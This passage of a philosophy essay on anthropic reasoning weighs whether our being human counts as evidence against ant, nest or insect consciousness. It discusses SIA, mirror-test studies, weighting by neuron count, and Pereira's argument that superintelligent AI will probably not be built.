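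He didn't need this answer, because most animals belong to common species, even though most species are rare. A random animal should therefore expect to be in a common species, as we are. On his figures, the second most common species has 27% as many members as the first, and the third has 12%, so more than half of all the animals in the size class belong to the most common species.

The extra weight that the self-indication assumption (SIA) gives to larger populations cancels the whole effect, as it did with birth ranks. If H is the number of humans and N the number of humans and ants together, then

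P(ants conscious | you are human) / P(ants not conscious | you are human) = [P(ants conscious) × N × H/N] / [P(ants not conscious) × H × 1] = P(ants conscious) / P(ants not conscious).

Neal (2006) proves a more general result in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. If you combine SIA with random sampling, the reference class makes no difference, as long as it includes everyone who could have observed what you have. Neal would rather drop both assumptions and ask how likely each theory makes it that somebody with exactly your memories exists, which doesn't depend on whether ants are conscious.

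A correspondent called Jason made much the same point to Standish on the Everything List, saying that human experiences exist whether or not ants have any. Standish replied in March 2008 that thought experiments don't work here and that we can't define the reference class arbitrarily. That is a fair response to Jason's example about batches of men and women, but it doesn't answer his simpler point about ants.

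### Mirrors, bees and nests

In the same exchange, Standish also gives an argument that doesn't depend on numbers. He says that a physical process carries information only if some observer interprets it. Consciousness can't depend on an outside observer, so a conscious process has to interpret itself, which makes it self-aware. He requires only that a creature be capable of self-awareness, not that it be self-aware at every waking moment.

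Standish uses mirror tests as evidence of which animals have this capacity. Researchers mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watch whether it touches the mark on its own body. Jason objected that the test favours animals that rely on sight. Dogs fail it, but they may recognise their own scent, and humans would probably fail an equivalent test based on scent. Standish agreed and said he had made the same point in *Theory of Nothing*.

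Since that book came out, some unexpected animals have passed the mirror test. Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported in 2019 that cleaner wrasse, which are small reef fish, scraped their throats after seeing a mark there in a mirror. Marie-Claire and Roger Cammaerts had reported in 2015 that ants pass too. Ants with a blue dot on the front of the head groomed themselves when they saw their reflection. They did not if the dot was ant-coloured or on the back of the head, where they couldn't see it, so they were probably not just reacting to the feel of the paint.

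Neither result shows that the animals have experiences. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off other fish and may just dislike anything that looks like a parasite. But the results are still a problem for Standish, because if passing is good evidence of self-awareness, some ants have it, and if it isn't, the test gives him little reason to exclude the animals that fail.

Other research has made insect consciousness more credible. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that insect brains contain structures that do the same job as the parts of the vertebrate midbrain they think support basic experience. In 2022, a team including Lars Chittka found that bumblebees repeatedly roll small balls for no reward, which looks like play. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a large group of scientists and philosophers signed in 2024, says there is at least a realistic possibility that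 insects are conscious.

None of this would persuade someone who accepts the direct count of ants. If you are 2.5 million times more likely to find yourself human when ants are not conscious, the evidence from ants would have to favour consciousness by 2.5 million to one just to restore the original odds, and no behavioural experiment is that decisive. Standish's reasoning would therefore let a philosopher overrule entomologists, just as SIA lets the presumptuous philosopher overrule physicists.

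Standish suggests that whole nests might be conscious even if single ants are not. If a nest has 10,000 ants on average, there are about 250 nests per person. Your chance of being human if nests are conscious is then about one in 250, much higher than if every ant were conscious. Finding yourself human is still evidence against conscious nests, but good enough experiments could outweigh it.

### Giving richer minds more weight

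All these calculations assume that a creature is either conscious or not. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik argues that there is no sharp line between the two, so a "set of observers" is not well defined. He asks whether a computer program that prints one of its own variables, or two mirrors facing each other, would count.

One solution is to give creatures different weights. Carter (2011), in *Anthropic measure of hominid (and other) terrestrials*, gives each creature an "anthropic quotient", which is how much its experience counts per unit of time, with the average human adult set at 1. On the common view that fish have feelings and lobsters don't, fish have a quotient above zero and lobsters have zero. Like Standish, Carter thinks our being human is evidence against much consciousness in other animals, but he concludes only that a substantial quotient is less plausible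 for human infants and for animals outside the human line.

Bostrom similarly suggests in *Observation Selection Theory* that a mind running at twice the speed should count for twice as many moments, and wonders in a footnote whether clearer or more intense moments should also be more likely to be drawn. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, turns this into a rule that one should reason as if one's present moment were drawn at random from all moments, with each weighted by how much conscious experience it contains. Pereira compares this to the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans.

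On this view, ants can be slightly conscious without making it surprising that we are human. That depends on how much weight ants get, and Pereira admits that we lack a workable measure of consciousness. A crude test is to weight each animal by its number of neurons. A human has about 86 billion and an ant about 250,000, so the 2.5 million ants per person together have roughly seven times as many neurons as the person does. Your chance of being human would then be about 12%, which isn't surprising. Nematodes are a harder case, because there are about 57 billion of them per person, and at 302 neurons each they would together have about 200 times as many neurons as the person does.

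Pereira then applies the rule to artificial intelligence that surpasses the cleverest human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. If we build one such system, we or the systems themselves will probably build many, and together they would have most of the conscious experience there ever is. A single enormous system would have the same effect. Either case would make us very untypical, so Pereira concludes that we probably won't build any.

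Pereira considers the reply that superintelligent systems might use their computing power to simulate minds like ours, which would make human-level experience common again. Pereira doubts that the simulated people would outweigh the systems themselves, because a computer can't do more work by running a simulation than it could do without one. The argument gives no specific reason why superintelligence couldn't be built. It applies to the universe as a whole, so if such systems are rare elsewhere, we could build some here without making human experience atypical.

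Like the Doomsday Argument, this argument depends on a very wide reference class. Bostrom could exclude minds so different from ours, and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) would cancel the effect. The weighting is also circular. Pereira adopts it because humans would not otherwise be typical among animals, and then uses our typicality to predict the future.

The argument also works only if superintelligent systems would be conscious. John Searle holds that no digital computer could be. Pereira replies that neurons follow rules just as blindly as computers do, and that we might also build a conscious machine that works more like a brain. Standish, however, explains why we aren't ants by denying that ants, which we know exist, are conscious, and the same explanation could apply to superintelligent machines. We don't yet know whether they will exist, and our being human would be just as unsurprising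 if they turned out to be common but not conscious.
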